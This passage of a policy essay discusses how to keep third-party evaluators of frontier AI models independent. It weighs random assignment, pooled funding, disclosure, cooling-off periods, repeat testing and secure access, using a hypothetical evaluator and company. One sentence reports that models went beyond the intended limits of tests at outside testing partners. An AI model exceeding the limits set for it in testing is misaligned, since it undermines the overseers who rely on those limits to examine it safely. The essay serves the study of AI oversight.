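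This is strong evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. The law also required factories to let auditors in, while most AI evaluators need the company's permission. AI evaluations are also harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which an engineer can measure again in an afternoon, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about what N5 can do.

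It may take less bias to change findings that depend on judgement. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was wider on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender.

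Marking N5's answers to virology questions is more like rating an offender than measuring soot, because it relies more on the marker's judgement. One inexpensive precaution against bias is to hide which company made the model, as the AI Security Institute's code names can do. This works less well for people who interact with the model directly, because they can often recognise it.

### What the remedies cost

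Random assignment would stop evaluators from competing to please the company. If a regulator drew Calder's name from a list, Calder couldn't improve its chances of getting the next job by being gentle with Northgate. However, the regulator would have to draw from evaluators with the same specialism, since a team that is good at hacking can't replace virologists. If four organisations can test for biological dangers, but one has just worked for Northgate and another is busy, only two are left in the draw. The regulator may also get the weaker one, or one that needs weeks to learn Northgate's systems.

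A central fund would separate an evaluator's income from the company it assesses. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into one. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic also supports pooled or government funding in the long term.

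The cost would be manageable. Specialists told Stein and colleagues that a deep test of one model would take 10 to 100 people one month. At $25,000 per person per month, testing 20 important models a year would cost $5 million to $50 million. Split equally among the six companies that signed the accord, that would be about $0.8 million to $8.3 million each per year, which is very little for companies of their size.

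A bigger difficulty is control of the fund, because if contributions are voluntary, a company can threaten to stop paying after a bad report. Britain avoids this in nuclear safety by letting the regulator recover its costs from the industry, but a similar levy on AI companies would require legislation. A fund also wouldn't guarantee evaluators access. METR and Transluce already refuse payment from the companies they assess, but they still need those companies' permission to examine their systems.

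Disclosing ties takes almost no effort. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the voluntary standard, and report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But readers rarely know how far to discount a finding. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar and earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount their advice enough. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator, which can choose another evaluator or take a task away from the one with ties.

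Cooling-off periods shrink the pool of evaluators more than other safeguards do. Suppose 80 people outside companies and governments can carry out deep tests, and 50 of them have worked with an AI company in the past year. Barring all 50 leaves 30, enough for only three teams of ten, so a fourth model released that month would have to wait. If the regulator barred only the 15 who had worked with Northgate, the company being evaluated, it would still have 65 people, or six full teams. This narrower rule removes the most obvious conflict and excludes far fewer people, but it still allows evaluators who have worked for Northgate's competitors.

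A ban on joining an AI company afterwards is also expensive for the evaluator. An engineer who earns $150,000 and could earn $1 million at Northgate would lose $850,000 by waiting a year, even if the regulator kept paying their salary. Some good engineers would refuse to work for the regulator on those terms. A shorter ban that covered only the company they assessed would discourage fewer of them.

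Repeat testing by public staff can deter leniency as well as catch it. Let *g* be what an evaluator gains by softening a finding, *q* the chance that the regulator repeats the test, *d* the chance that its staff then notice, and *L* what the evaluator loses if they do. Softening the finding doesn't pay if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Suppose Calder could gain a $300,000 contract from Northgate by softening its findings, but would lose $2 million of future public work if caught. If the regulator's staff notice half of the softened findings in the tests they repeat, they need to repeat more than 30 per cent of tests, or at least seven of 20, to make Calder's expected loss exceed its gain. If each repeat takes ten people a month, that requires about six full-time employees for a year. If staff notice only one in five, they have to repeat more than 75 per cent. Skilled staff can therefore deter Calder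 by repeating fewer tests. This calculation doesn't apply to evaluators who are biased without realising it, but repeating their tests may still expose their mistakes.

Secure access could make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Companies often limit what outsiders see because they fear leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk, including stolen models and passwords, and matches them to six types of access. It recommends precautions such as time limits and letting evaluators see only what they need. If companies and evaluators agreed on such measures in advance, a company would find it harder to refuse a particular request on security grounds. Google, which had an interest in what the two sides agree on, supported the project.

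The fears have some basis, as OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside testing partners. Secure facilities, vetting and monitoring take money and time, which small non-profits may struggle to find. A secure room at the company's offices also gives the company more opportunity to watch the evaluators. Transluce, for example, will work on devices that OpenAI provides. A regulator's own experts could ask to use the regulator's equipment, or have the regulator's engineers check what the company records.

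A regulator that needs Calder's virologists could combine several of these measures instead of excluding Calder. Its own staff would decide what to test and pay Calder from public money. Calder would write the questions before learning which model they were for, and its virologists would mark the answers without seeing Northgate's name. The regulator's staff would then re-mark a random sample and compare the results. If Calder had advised Northgate on the safeguards under test, the regulator should find someone else for that part, even if it meant waiting.
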